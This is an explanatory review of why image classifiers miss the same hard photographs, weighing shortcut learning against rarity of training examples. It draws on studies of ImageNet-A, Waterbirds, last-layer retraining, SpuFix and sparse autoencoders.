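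Models trained on different data differ more in which pictures they get wrong than models with different architectures do. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared a ResNet-50 with other models that also had an ImageNet accuracy of 74% to 78%. They measured the share of pictures that only one of the two models classified correctly. This share was smallest when the models differed only in their random starting weights. It was larger when the training settings differed, followed by the architecture and then the training objective, and it was largest when the other model was trained on a different large dataset.

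Combining models that fail on different pictures can correct some of their errors. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined the ResNet-50, which scored 76.5%, with ALIGN, which was trained on web pictures and captions and scored 75.5%. The combination scored 83.4%. They also found that a CLIP model did better than the ResNet-50 on man-made things but worse on animals and other natural subjects.

This fits the large gap on ImageNet-A between CLIP and a ResNet-50 with similar ImageNet accuracy. But CLIP and ALIGN differ from the ResNet-50 in training objective as well as data, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note that the models with the most distinct errors tend to differ in both.

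The labels for factors of variation in ImageNet-X show similar weaknesses across many more models. Idrissi and colleagues found that among 209 models, overall accuracy predicts accuracy on each factor well, so two models that are equally accurate overall tend to be equally accurate on pictures with unusual textures or partly hidden objects. They may still miss different pictures. If each misses a third of the 283 texture pictures, they could miss the same 94 or have no error in common.

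### Choosing hard pictures with one group of models

Researchers can test whether failures transfer between models by choosing hard pictures with one group of models and measuring the accuracy of another. According to Karl Li, ImageNet-D applies this test to generated images. It keeps the images that several models got wrong, and these also lowered the accuracy of a model that was not used to choose them. ImageNet-D is weaker evidence about photographs, because models may fail on the same generated images partly due to flaws in the images, such as badly drawn objects.

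Li also describes OODSelect, a method that uses the gradients of models' outputs to select difficult examples. On the selected subsets, the relation between models' accuracies held even for models that were not used in the selection. Li likewise used separate models for choosing and testing, which supports his own finding that the worst pairing of objects and backgrounds transfers to other models.

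Guo's hard ImageNet pictures provide similar evidence for real photographs. Models that had no part in choosing the pictures got most of them wrong. After Guo removed those with wrong labels or extra objects, the models' accuracy doubled, but they still got most of the remaining pictures wrong. The difficulty therefore transfers between models even when the labels are correct, but much less than the full set suggests.

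### Why the errors coincide

Most of these networks learned from the same 1.28 million photographs, but that can't be the main reason they agree. When Meding and colleagues trained networks on separate samples of the data, error consistency stayed at about 0.7. The type of picture in the collection probably matters more. A pose that is rare in ImageNet will be rare in any random sample of it, so networks trained on different samples will all have seen few examples of it.

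Wrong test labels also cause shared failures, because every network that names the real object is marked wrong on the same picture. Studies disagree about the size of this effect. Meding and colleagues found that label errors had only a minor influence on their group of impossible pictures. Guo found that most of his classifiers' shared failures with a definite new label had originally been labeled wrong.

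Differences in method explain much of the disagreement. Meding and colleagues used an earlier list of label errors, which covers about 6% of the validation set, while Guo used newer labels, under which about twice as many of the original labels are wrong. His 66 classifiers also had far fewer failures in common than the 13 ResNet-18 variants. As more classifiers are compared and the strongest ones improve, the pictures that all of them miss include fewer that are merely hard, so wrong labels make up a larger share. On ImageNet-A, wrong labels can explain only a small part of the transfer to the networks of 2019, because those networks missed 98% of the photographs and only an estimated 6% to 10% are mislabeled.

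Networks may also fail together because they all receive the same 224-pixel central crop, in which a distant lizard is tiny. Enlarging the pictures helped all five of Taesiri and colleagues' ImageNet-trained networks, so some of the shared difficulty comes from how the images are prepared. But CLIP does well with the standard crop, so the crop doesn't make the photographs impossible to classify. Measuring the same networks' error consistency with several crops would show how much of their agreement depends on the framing.

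Some pictures are also hard for both people and classifiers to recognise. Li and colleagues found that classifiers did worse on the ImageNet-A pictures that their volunteers had missed, as one would expect if those pictures show too little of the object. The volunteers saw photographs cropped to the object, so a distant or cluttered scene can't explain why they missed them.

People can also tell fairly well which pictures networks will miss. Meding and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures, one trivial for networks and one impossible, and asked which one a network would find easier. The participants chose correctly 81.4% of the time. In a second experiment, eight people described 300 pictures. The models' average accuracy was 64% on pictures with a clear main object and 37% on pictures without one. It was 61% when the objects looked normal and 34% when they were presented very oddly.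 Many of the shared failures therefore have causes that people can see, such as several competing objects or an unusual view.

A person can predict that a network will fail on a picture and still recognise the object in it. On the cropped ImageNet-A photographs, the best classifier missed more than twice as many pictures as either volunteer. Each volunteer therefore recognised the object in more than half of the pictures the classifier missed, even if the classifier also missed every picture that the volunteer did.

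## Shortcut learning or rarity as the explanation

Classifiers tend to miss the same photographs, and both of the usual explanations for their errors predict this. One is shortcut learning, in which a network relies too heavily on a cue such as pasture or a feeder. The other is rarity, meaning that the network saw too few similar photographs in training. Hendrycks and colleagues use both to explain errors on ImageNet-A, and many of its photographs fit either explanation.

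### Two claims that could be false

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, classify the rules a network could learn by how well they generalize. Some fit the training pictures but fail on new pictures of the same kind. Shortcuts work on both but fail when conditions change, whereas the intended rule still works.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" illustrates the problem with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons were always in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels (moons were smaller), and nothing in the training pictures showed which rule the researchers wanted. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

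This definition is too broad to separate the two accounts, because a rule that uses the training data as well as possible can also fail when conditions change. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, and defines one only by comparison with another feature.

A narrower version of the shortcut account claims that a real network gives a cue more weight than an ideal classifier would. The ideal classifier uses all the evidence in the pixels, along with how often each cue occurs with each class. The claim is false if both respond equally to a change in the cue.

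The rarity claim is that the training set had too few photographs of a certain kind for the network to learn what the object looks like in them. The claim is false if the network still fails after training on many more such photographs, or if it can learn to recognise the object in them without training on more of them.

### A camel on grass

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95% of the cows and 5% of the camels on grass and the rest on sand. Let $R$ be the evidence from the animal itself, meaning how many times more likely its pixels are if it is a camel than if it is a cow. For an animal on grass, Bayes' rule gives

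$$\frac{P(\text{camel})}{P(\text{cow})}=R\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}=\frac{R}{19}$$

On grass, the odds are 19 to 1 for "cow" before the classifier considers the animal itself. If the camel is large and clear, with $R=1{,}000$, the odds become about 53 to 1 for "camel", a probability of 98%, and the ideal classifier gets it right. If the camel is small and blurred, with $R=10$, the probability of "camel" is only about 34%, so the ideal classifier answers "cow". This is the best answer, because about two thirds of the animals on grass that look like this are cows.

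The calculation assumes that an animal's appearance doesn't depend on its background once the species is known. This is often false of real photographs. Tall grass hides legs, and camels on grass may mostly be zoo animals photographed up close. The calculation also assumes that new photographs have the same mix of animals and backgrounds as the training set. ImageNet-A's filter changes that mix, so even an ideal classifier trained on ImageNet would make more errors there.

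A real network may weigh the two kinds of evidence differently. Let $a$ be the weight it gives the animal and $b$ the weight it gives the background:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{camel})}{P(\text{cow})}=a\log R-b\log 19$$

The ideal classifier has $a=b=1$. A network that relies too much on the background might have $b=2$, while one that has learned too little about camels might have $a=\tfrac12$. The table gives each classifier's confidence in "camel" for a camel on grass.

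| Evidence from the animal ($R$) | Ideal classifier (%) | Background counted double (%) | Animal counted half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | 3 | 14 |
| 100 | 84 | 22 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 73 | 62 |
| 10,000 | 99.8 | 97 | 84 |

The two flawed networks misclassify the same photographs, those with $R$ below 361, while the ideal classifier errs only when $R$ is below 19. A list of errors therefore can't show which flaw a network has.

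Replacing the grass with sand could distinguish the two flawed networks. The swap should multiply the odds of "camel" by 361 for both the ideal classifier and the network that gives the animal half its proper weight, but by about 130,000 for the network that gives the background twice its proper weight. The test works only if the networks' confidences are accurate. The two flawed networks differ only in scale, so a network that undervalues the animal and is also overconfident would look like one that overvalues the background.

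Changing the training data can help distinguish rarity from shortcut learning. If the network fails because it has seen too few camels on grass, adding more of them should help. If it fails because it relies too much on the background, changing the proportion of camels shown on grass should help even without any new camel photographs.

### Why training favours simple cues

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for a family of regression models, relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions on new data of the same kind. The question is why a network would rely on such a feature too much.

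One reason is that training favours simple features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's complexity by how many cuts along it are needed to separate the classes. A feature that is high for one class and low for the other needs one cut, while a feature whose values alternate between the classes in five bands needs four.

One study trained networks on artificial data with one simple feature and many complex ones. Any one of these features was enough to classify every example, but the networks used only the simple one, even when there were 249 complex features. Shuffling the values of all the complex features had no effect on the networks' answers, while shuffling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance.

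The same happened with pictures made by placing a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four networks, including ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet, relied entirely on the digit, even though GoogLeNet could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

In these experiments the simple feature was as reliable as the complex ones, so a network lost no accuracy on similar data by using it alone. Shah and colleagues then changed the simple feature so that it could classify only 95% of examples, while each seven-band complex feature could still classify all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored 94% to 95% on new examples. When they removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex features and scored 100%.

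This is overreliance, as in the shortcut account, because an ideal classifier would have used the complex features. The networks also had enough examples, since the same number was enough once the simple feature was gone. They reached at least 98% accuracy on the training data, so they must have fitted most of the examples that the simple feature couldn't classify individually, without learning the general rule.

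These results come from small networks and artificial data. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features in photographs are simple in the same sense. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work used partly artificial data because "feature" had no general, rigorous definition. They propose a definition and prove simplicity bias for networks with a single hidden layer.

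*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) compares networks with the statistically optimal classifier. It separately varies how well a feature predicts the label and how easily the network can pick it up (its availability). In both vector and image tasks, the networks relied on the features differently from the optimal classifier, and they could favour a more available feature over a more predictive one. Background colour and fine texture are probably more available than an animal's outline, but that would have to be measured for each class.

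### Memorising the exceptions

Large networks can also memorise the exceptions to a cue. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, argue that training favours whichever rule leaves the fewest examples to memorise.

With 1,000 cows and 1,000 camels in the proportions above, a rule based only on the background gets 100 of them wrong. If a rule based only on the animal gets 15% wrong, or 300, because some animals are blurred or partly hidden, then the background rule leaves fewer photographs to memorise. It is also more accurate overall on new photographs in the same proportions, at 95% against 85%, but it gets every camel on grass wrong.

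Sagawa and colleagues tested the idea on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender. They gave photographs from rare groups extra weight in training and measured the error on the worst group, such as blond men. On CelebA, the smallest network got 25.6% of the worst group wrong. The largest networks fitted every training photograph and had a lower average error, but they got more than 60% of that group wrong. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models that fitted all the training data.

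Discarding photographs until every group was the same size as the smallest left 3.4% of CelebA's training set. A large network trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on the full set, had a similar average error of 11.3%.

This is strong evidence against a simple version of the rarity account. The number of photographs of blond men stayed the same, yet the error on them fell from over 60% to about 15%. In the cow and camel example, if photographs are discarded until 50 remain in each group, a model has to memorise 100 errors if it uses the background rule and only 30 if it uses the animal rule, so the animal rule now requires less memorisation.

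It is less clear how far this applies to ImageNet. Sagawa and colleagues' tasks have two classes and one dominant cue, and their theorem assumes the cue matches the label in at least 99.95% of the training examples. Many ImageNet cues are much weaker. For example, most of the hummingbird photographs show no feeder.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that networks can rely on a cue other than the object even when the object alone always identifies the class. They give two reasons for this and prove them for linear classifiers.

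One is that separating more examples takes larger weights, probably because a larger collection includes harder examples. A classifier trained for long enough tends towards the smallest weights that separate all the examples by a fixed margin. It can do this by using the background for the many typical photographs and the animal for the few exceptions. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to separate only the exceptions by the animal, divided by the size needed to separate everything that way. If the background feature is $+1$ or $-1$, its weight $w$ satisfies

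$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w\;\le\;\frac1r-1$$

When the exceptions are few and $r$ is 0.04, $w$ is at least 0.6. Reversing the background lowers an example's score by at least 1.2, enough to change the answer for an example that just met the required margin of 1. When $r$ is 0.9, $w$ is at most 0.11 and the background has little effect.

The other reason is that training is slow to undo its early steps. At the start, every photograph affects the weights about equally, so a background that matches the label 95% of the time gains weight at a rate of $0.95-0.05=0.9$, compared with 1 for an animal feature that always matches. Later steps would remove this weight, but they shrink as the errors shrink. The background's share of the score falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, so halving the share it had after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps.

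To isolate this second effect, Nagarajan and colleagues started with a training set in which a spurious cue agreed with the label as often as it disagreed, then duplicated the agreeing examples until they outnumbered the others by 10 to 1. The copies added no new pictures, but networks trained with them relied more on the cue. This held for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. The digits are clearer evidence because the CIFAR-10 network had only 5,000 different pictures to learn from and wasn't very accurate, so an ideal classifier with equally weak evidence about the objects would also have used the cue.

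*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how this happens in ordinary training. Once the network uses the cue to classify typical photographs confidently, those photographs contribute little to further learning. A photograph of a cow on grass that is already classified with 99% confidence changes the weights only a hundredth as much as it would at zero confidence. The network then learns little more about what cows look like and overfits the exceptions.

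### When scarcity creates the shortcut

The two explanations can also be combined, with rarity leading to shortcut learning. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports that shortcuts come to dominate a network's saliency maps for classes with few training examples. For example, a network trained on few photographs of camels may learn to rely on the sand instead of the hump. Saliency maps are only weak evidence that this happens.

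A failure that seems to come from rarity can also turn out to involve a cue. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a network to tell cats from dogs on pictures that were mostly tinted blue, with a minority tinted green. The tint was unrelated to the label, but accuracy fell by at least 20 points when all the test pictures were green. They trace the failure to a less visible correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels.

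Some failures may come from neither shortcut learning nor rarity. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that networks can do worse on one group than another, even when the groups are equally large and there is no obvious shortcut, because the first group's pictures are more complex for the network.

### Checking the predictions

The table sets out what each account predicts for five kinds of experiment.

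| Experiment | If the network overvalues cues | If it saw too few such photographs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping to the object | Large gain | Gain if the setting is rare, little if the object itself looks unusual | Gains of 11 to 29 points on ImageNet-A, but many errors remain |
| Swapping backgrounds | Even clear, familiar objects fail | Mainly unfamiliar objects fail | Large losses for airplanes, almost none for dogs |
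| Adding data | Little gain unless the proportions change | Steady gain | Gains, but usually with changed proportions or labels |
| Augmentation aimed at a cue | Large gain | Small gain | Small gain |
| Comparing models | Same photographs and same wrong labels | Same photographs, more varied wrong labels | Same photographs; error consistency ignores the labels |

Cropping doesn't distinguish shortcut learning from rarity well, because even the ideal classifier does better when a misleading background is gone. The photographs that networks still misclassify after cropping are more informative. Taesiri and colleagues found that 0.39% of ImageNet's validation pictures were misclassified by every one of their ImageNet-trained networks on all 324 crops. Some of these pictures showed the object in an uncommon form or pose, which fits the rarity account. Others were too dark or blurred, contained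 several objects, or were illusions, such as a shadow that looked like a staircase.

The background swaps give some support to both accounts. In Karl Li's pasted pictures, as the rarity account predicts, the background hardly mattered for dogs, which are plentiful in ImageNet. But it mattered a great deal for airplanes, which did worst on buildings. Buildings appear in 37% of COCO's airplane photographs, so at those frequencies the presence of a building can favour another class over airplane by at most $1/0.37$, or 2.7 to 1. A clear view of an airplane should easily outweigh that, so the poor results on buildings suggest shortcut learning.

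The comparison isn't conclusive, though. In the pasted pictures the building fills the background, so there is no sky, and an ideal classifier would count the missing sky as further evidence against an airplane. The networks also learned from ImageNet, where the frequencies may differ. Li describes a method from 2026, Shift-Reliance Alignment, that makes a cue suggest the wrong answer and compares the effect with a matched control. The control helps separate the cue's effect from the editing's, but to judge whether the network overvalues the cue, we would still need to know how often it appears with each class in training.

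Training on ImageNet-21K raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, as the rarity account predicts, but it also changed the labels and the mix of settings, so the shortcut account could explain the gain too. Beery and colleagues kept the mix more nearly constant by adding photographs from the same camera locations, and accuracy at new locations barely rose. This agrees with Geirhos and colleagues' view that shortcuts don't disappear as a dataset grows, but the rarity account would also predict it if new locations count as the rare cases.

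Adapting Sagawa and colleagues' experiment to ImageNet would be a better test. Researchers could keep every training photograph of a stingray out of water and discard most of those in water. If the network then recognised more stingrays on beaches, the imbalance between the two kinds of photograph was the problem. If only adding new photographs of beached stingrays helped, the problem was that the training set had too few of them.

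### Augmentation on ImageNet-A

Augmentation can target a particular cue or simply make the training pictures more varied. Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with seven methods and tested them on ImageNet-A.

| Training method | What it does | ImageNet-A top-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | trains on pixel changes computed to cause errors | 1.68 |
| Ordinary training | | 2.17 |
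| Style transfer | replaces surface textures with those of paintings | 2.30 |
| AugMix | blends several altered versions of a picture | 3.8 |
| Cutout | hides random regions | 4.4 |
| MoEx | swaps feature statistics between pictures | 5.5 |
| Mixup | blends two pictures and their labels | 6.6 |
| CutMix | pastes a region of one picture into another | 7.3 |

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to tiny pixel patterns, but it did worse than ordinary training, so those patterns are probably not a main cause of the errors. Neither adversarial training nor style transfer targets backgrounds or accompanying objects, so their poor results are not evidence against those causes.

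Shortcut learning and rarity can each explain why CutMix did best. Pasting part of one photograph into another weakens the link between an object and its usual surroundings, and it also creates scenes missing from the training set. But CutMix classified only about 385 more of the 7,500 photographs correctly than ordinary training did. On the steep trend that Taori and colleagues found, an improvement of about two thirds of a percentage point on ImageNet would be enough to produce that gain.

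Replacing backgrounds in training is a more direct test of the shortcut account. Xiao and colleagues showed that a network trained this way can learn to ignore the background. Li, Chen and colleagues found a smaller gain on ImageNet-A than the trend predicts, but they altered very few of the training photographs.

### Which wrong label

The high error consistency between networks fits both accounts, but the wrong labels could help distinguish them. A misleading cue should make different networks tend to choose the same wrong class, such as "hummingbird" for a feeder, whereas an unfamiliar pose with no such cue should produce more varied answers, as with the swimming alligator.

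ImageNet-A limits how many photographs it includes of each confusion between classes, so it is poor evidence of how often classifiers repeat the same mistakes. The dragonfly photographs from before that limit was applied are more useful, and most of them showed the same few confusions. A few common cues explain this pattern more easily than many unrelated rare poses do. But some of these confusions may be with classes that simply look like dragonflies, and checking this would require a list of the most common wrong labels.

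## What the errors show about learned features

A network may misclassify a photograph because it lacks features that respond to the object as it appears there. It may have those features, but if the object covers only a cell or two of the final grid, averaging over the grid can dilute their response. Or the object's features may remain strong after the averaging but be outweighed by others, such as features that respond to pasture.

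In ResNet-50's score formula, missing features are a fault in the values $f_{ik}$, outweighed features are a fault in the weights $w_{ck}$, and a lost object results from averaging over 49 positions. New weights in the last layer can correct for outweighed features, and a better crop can recover a lost object, but missing features require retraining the rest of the network. Researchers can therefore try the two easier remedies first and see which errors remain.

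### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether features of the object are present but outweighed. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the whole network in the usual way on photographs with a misleading cue.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Take a small set of other photographs in which the cue is useless, for example with as many waterbirds on land as on water, and run them through the frozen network to get their features.
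4. Fit a new last layer to those features.

With two classes, the last step is logistic regression. It chooses weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i)\;+\;\lambda\sum_k |w_k|$$

where $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the confidence in the right label for photograph $i$. The second term pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

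Suppose that in a photograph of a duck in front of a forest, the bird feature is +1, which favors "waterbird", and the background feature is −1, which favors "landbird". With a weight of 1 on the bird and 1.5 on the background, the score is −0.5 and the answer is "landbird". If the weights are refit on photographs where trees appear equally often behind both kinds of bird, the background no longer helps predict the label, so its weight can drop to 0. With weights of 2 and 0, the score is +2, although the features haven't changed.

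The table shows results for ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of class and cue that the network classifies least accurately, such as waterbirds on land or blond men.

| Dataset | Worst group before (%) | Worst group after (%) | Average before (%) | Average after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |

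Most of the errors in the worst groups therefore came from the weights. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points in both cases because it reflects the training mix, in which the cue usually helps.

A second experiment led to the same conclusion without retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then tested them on birds against plain grey backgrounds.

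| Training photographs | Worst group, natural backgrounds (%) | Worst group, grey backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches half the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network that never saw a mismatched bird in training recognised the birds about as well as the others once the background was removed. The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned the background cue from Waterbirds, yet it still did much worse on natural backgrounds. Its ImageNet pretraining may have taught it the cue, or the unfamiliar scenery may have made the birds harder to recognise.

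*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compares ordinary training with group DRO, which trains the network to reduce its loss on the group where that loss is highest. On Waterbirds, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, against 68.8% for ordinary training. After the last layer of each network was retrained, the figures were 90.0% and 91.1%. Across six datasets of images and text, no special training method beat ordinary training by more than 1 to 2 points once the last layer was retrained. The advantage of these methods therefore came mostly from how the last layer weighted the features, not from better features.

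### When retraining fails to help

The benefit of refitting the last layer depends heavily on how balanced the held-out photographs are across groups. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) investigated earlier reports that refitting helps even on unbalanced data. It found no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out photographs had the same mix of groups as the training set. The gains in the earlier reports came mainly from methods that balanced the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to photographs that the original network got wrong.

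This result bears on the dispute over shortcut learning. If the last layer gave the background more weight than its training data warranted, refitting it on fresh photographs with the same mix should probably have helped. The result suggests that the layer gives the background roughly the warranted weight, so any overreliance would have to come from the features it receives.

Refitting the last layer also can't recover features that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues reused Shah and colleagues' pictures, which show a handwritten digit above another image. When the digit always matched the label in training, the network got every mismatched picture wrong. Refitting the last layer still let it recognise the other image if that was a second digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much more complex than a digit. When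 the digit matched the label only 95% or 99% of the time, the network learned to tell cars from trucks nearly as well as one trained without digits.

Contextual cues in ImageNet are rarely reliable enough on their own, so a network also has to learn something about the objects. A network that associates feeders with hummingbirds, for example, has probably still learned to recognise hummingbirds in general, though it may have learned little about how they look in unusual poses.

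### Background and texture on ImageNet

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried the method on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Refitting its last layer on images of objects with random backgrounds improved accuracy on such images, and accuracy on the original photographs fell only slightly when the refitting set included them too.

For texture, the researchers refitted only the last layer on Stylized-ImageNet, whose images have repainted surfaces. The table compares this with training the whole network on the same images. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

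| Training | Decisions matching the outline (%) | ImageNet top-1 (%) | ImageNet-R top-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 21.4 | 76.0 | 23.8 |
| New last layer, stylized pictures | 34.0 | 65.1 | 24.6 |
| New last layer, both collections | 30.6 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| Whole network, stylized pictures | 81.4 | 60.3 | 26.9 |
| Whole network, both collections | 34.7 | 74.6 | 27.6 |

The ordinary network has some unused information about shape, since reweighting its existing features raised the share of decisions based on outline from 21% to 34%. But training the whole network on stylized pictures raised that share to 81%, so most of the increase required different features. Reweighting hardly helped on ImageNet-R, where no version got more than 28% right. These pictures resemble ImageNet-A's more than the Waterbirds pictures do, because the objects themselves look unusual.

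### Switching off spurious components

Neuhaus and colleagues offer a repair that needs no retraining and no new labels. Their method, SpuFix, starts from the 322 components that people had marked as spurious, such as the one for feeders in the "hummingbird" score. If $\alpha_{cl}$ is the contribution of component $l$ to the score of class $c$, and $S_c$ is the set of spurious components for that class, the repaired score is

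$$z_c^{\text{fix}}(x)=z_c(x)-\sum_{l\in S_c}\max\{\alpha_{cl}(x),0\}$$

A feeder can then no longer raise the "hummingbird" score through that component. To repair a different network, they find the direction in its features that varies most closely with $\alpha_{cl}$ over the class's training photographs and remove its positive contribution in the same way.

The table shows the effect on ImageNet accuracy and on the Spurious ImageNet score, where 1 is perfect.

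| Network | ImageNet top-1, before and after (%) | Spurious ImageNet, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used to find the components | 57.4, 56.8 | 0.630, 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8, 84.8 | 0.803, 0.819 |
| ViT-B | 81.1, 81.1 | 0.850, 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1, 87.1 | 0.882, 0.907 |

The repair barely reduces ordinary accuracy. Neuhaus and colleagues even see some of the first network's 0.6-point loss as an improvement, because the network had been getting some labels, such as "puck", from the cue alone. But the gains on other networks are small. SpuFix closes about a third of the gap to a perfect score for the first network, but only about 8% for ConvNeXt-L.

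SpuFix can only lower a class's score. It may stop a classifier from labeling a feeder "hummingbird", but if the object's own features are weak, the next-highest class may also be wrong. It also doesn't help when a network misses a microwave because the usual oven is absent.

### Availability and use

A network can compute two equally informative features and still rely mostly on one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* traces this to differences in availability. It also finds that, on naturalistic datasets, networks used in practice rely on features outside the object more than the statistics justify.

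The update rule for the last layer shows one way this could happen. Each step changes the weight $w_{ck}$ in proportion to $\bar f_k$, so it changes the feature's contribution to the score, $w_{ck}\bar f_k$, by

$$\eta\,(t_c-p_c)\,\bar f_k^{\,2}$$

If one feature is twice as strong as another, its contribution grows four times as fast, even if both predict the label equally well. Grass that fills 40 of the 49 positions produces a much larger average than a cow that fills four, so the grass's contribution grows faster at first.

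### Good features and a badly framed object

A network can recognise more objects when it doesn't have to find them first. Taesiri and colleagues report that AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet's validation pictures rises from 56% with the standard crop to 90.03% with the best of 324 crops for each picture. They suggest that newer networks may have gained accuracy largely by learning where to zoom, while using features much like AlexNet's.

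Random guessing would reach 32.4% with 324 different labels per picture, so chance could account for part of the 90%. With 36 crops, AlexNet still reaches 85.19%, against 3.6% for guessing. Even this comparison overstates what AlexNet recognises, because its wrong answers aren't random. If it could tell only that a picture shows one of ten similar dog breeds, and its answer changed from crop to crop, 36 tries would often include the right breed, even though the network had no features to tell the breeds apart. The result shows that the right class is usually among AlexNet's plausible answers, but it doesn't show that the network can recognise the object.

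Even with the best of 36 crops, AlexNet classified far fewer ImageNet-A photographs correctly than ResNet-50 or CLIP. Better framing was available to all three, so the newer networks' advantage probably comes from their features rather than mainly from better zooming. Taesiri and colleagues conclude that classifying unusual pictures requires better features as well as zooming.

Karjauv, who classified each cell of the final grid separately, also trained networks on artificial scenes of three to five symbols, labeling each scene with only one of them. The networks could do no better than guess which symbol the label referred to, and scored about 26%. Yet up to 94% of the cells covering a symbol were classified as a symbol in the scene. A single label per picture therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning features for everything in it.

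When the ResNet-50 misclassified an ImageNet-A photograph but predicted the right class in some cell, that cell may have responded to context rather than the object. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the same network predicted the right class in at least one background cell 28.7% of the time even when the object was painted over. For 33% of ImageNet-A photographs, the right class wasn't among the top five in any cell, so averaging across cells can't explain those errors. The object may have been too small to register, its features may have been outweighed within each cell, or the network may have had no suitable features.

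### Features that are missing or too narrow

The best evidence that classifiers are missing features comes from photographs that remain hard after cropping. On ImageNet-A-Plus, the best network that Li and colleagues tested got about half of the well-framed photographs wrong, although people can recognise the object in most of them.

Some errors suggest that the learned features are too narrow, such as the red fox labelled "flamingo". Others suggest that they are too broad, as when ordinary shoes led to the label "cowboy boot". Neither kind of error proves that the right features are missing. For example, the gauze above the misclassified monarch butterfly was still in the cropped picture, and its features may have outweighed the butterfly's.

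Researchers have begun to make this distinction for individual errors. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) uses a vision-language model to compare concepts in a classifier's features, checking, for example, that "metallic" is stronger than "tail" for a truck. It attributes 8 truck misclassifications to the features and 14 to the last layer. These counts are small and come from one class.

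Newer models show a similar division and can fail on the same test for different reasons. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) sorts 200 errors from each of three vision-language models on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. It labels 74% of LLaVA's errors "encoded but disconnected", a name suggesting that the information exists inside the model but doesn't reach the answer. The model's default answer prevailed in 79% of Qwen's errors and 42% of InternVL3's.

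### Looking for features with sparse autoencoders

A single number in a network's features often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to see what the network has learned. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small extra network that converts a feature vector $x$ into a longer list $f(x)$, in which nearly all values are zero, and then reconstructs $x$ from the list. Training minimises

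$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1$$

where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets the pressure towards zeros. Each entry in the list should then correspond to one recognisable thing, such as a wing or a patch of water. As *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes, researchers can test that interpretation by changing the entry and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

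*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) switched off selected entries in a CLIP model and tested it on Waterbirds. The best of 36 combinations of layer and autoencoder, at layer 5, raised worst-group accuracy from 22.43% to 36.6% and overall accuracy from 68.81% to 70.07%. Several other combinations lowered worst-group accuracy. Switching off random entries at layer 5 left worst-group accuracy unchanged, so the choice of entries mattered. But 36.6% is far below the 90% or more that other networks reach with a new last layer.

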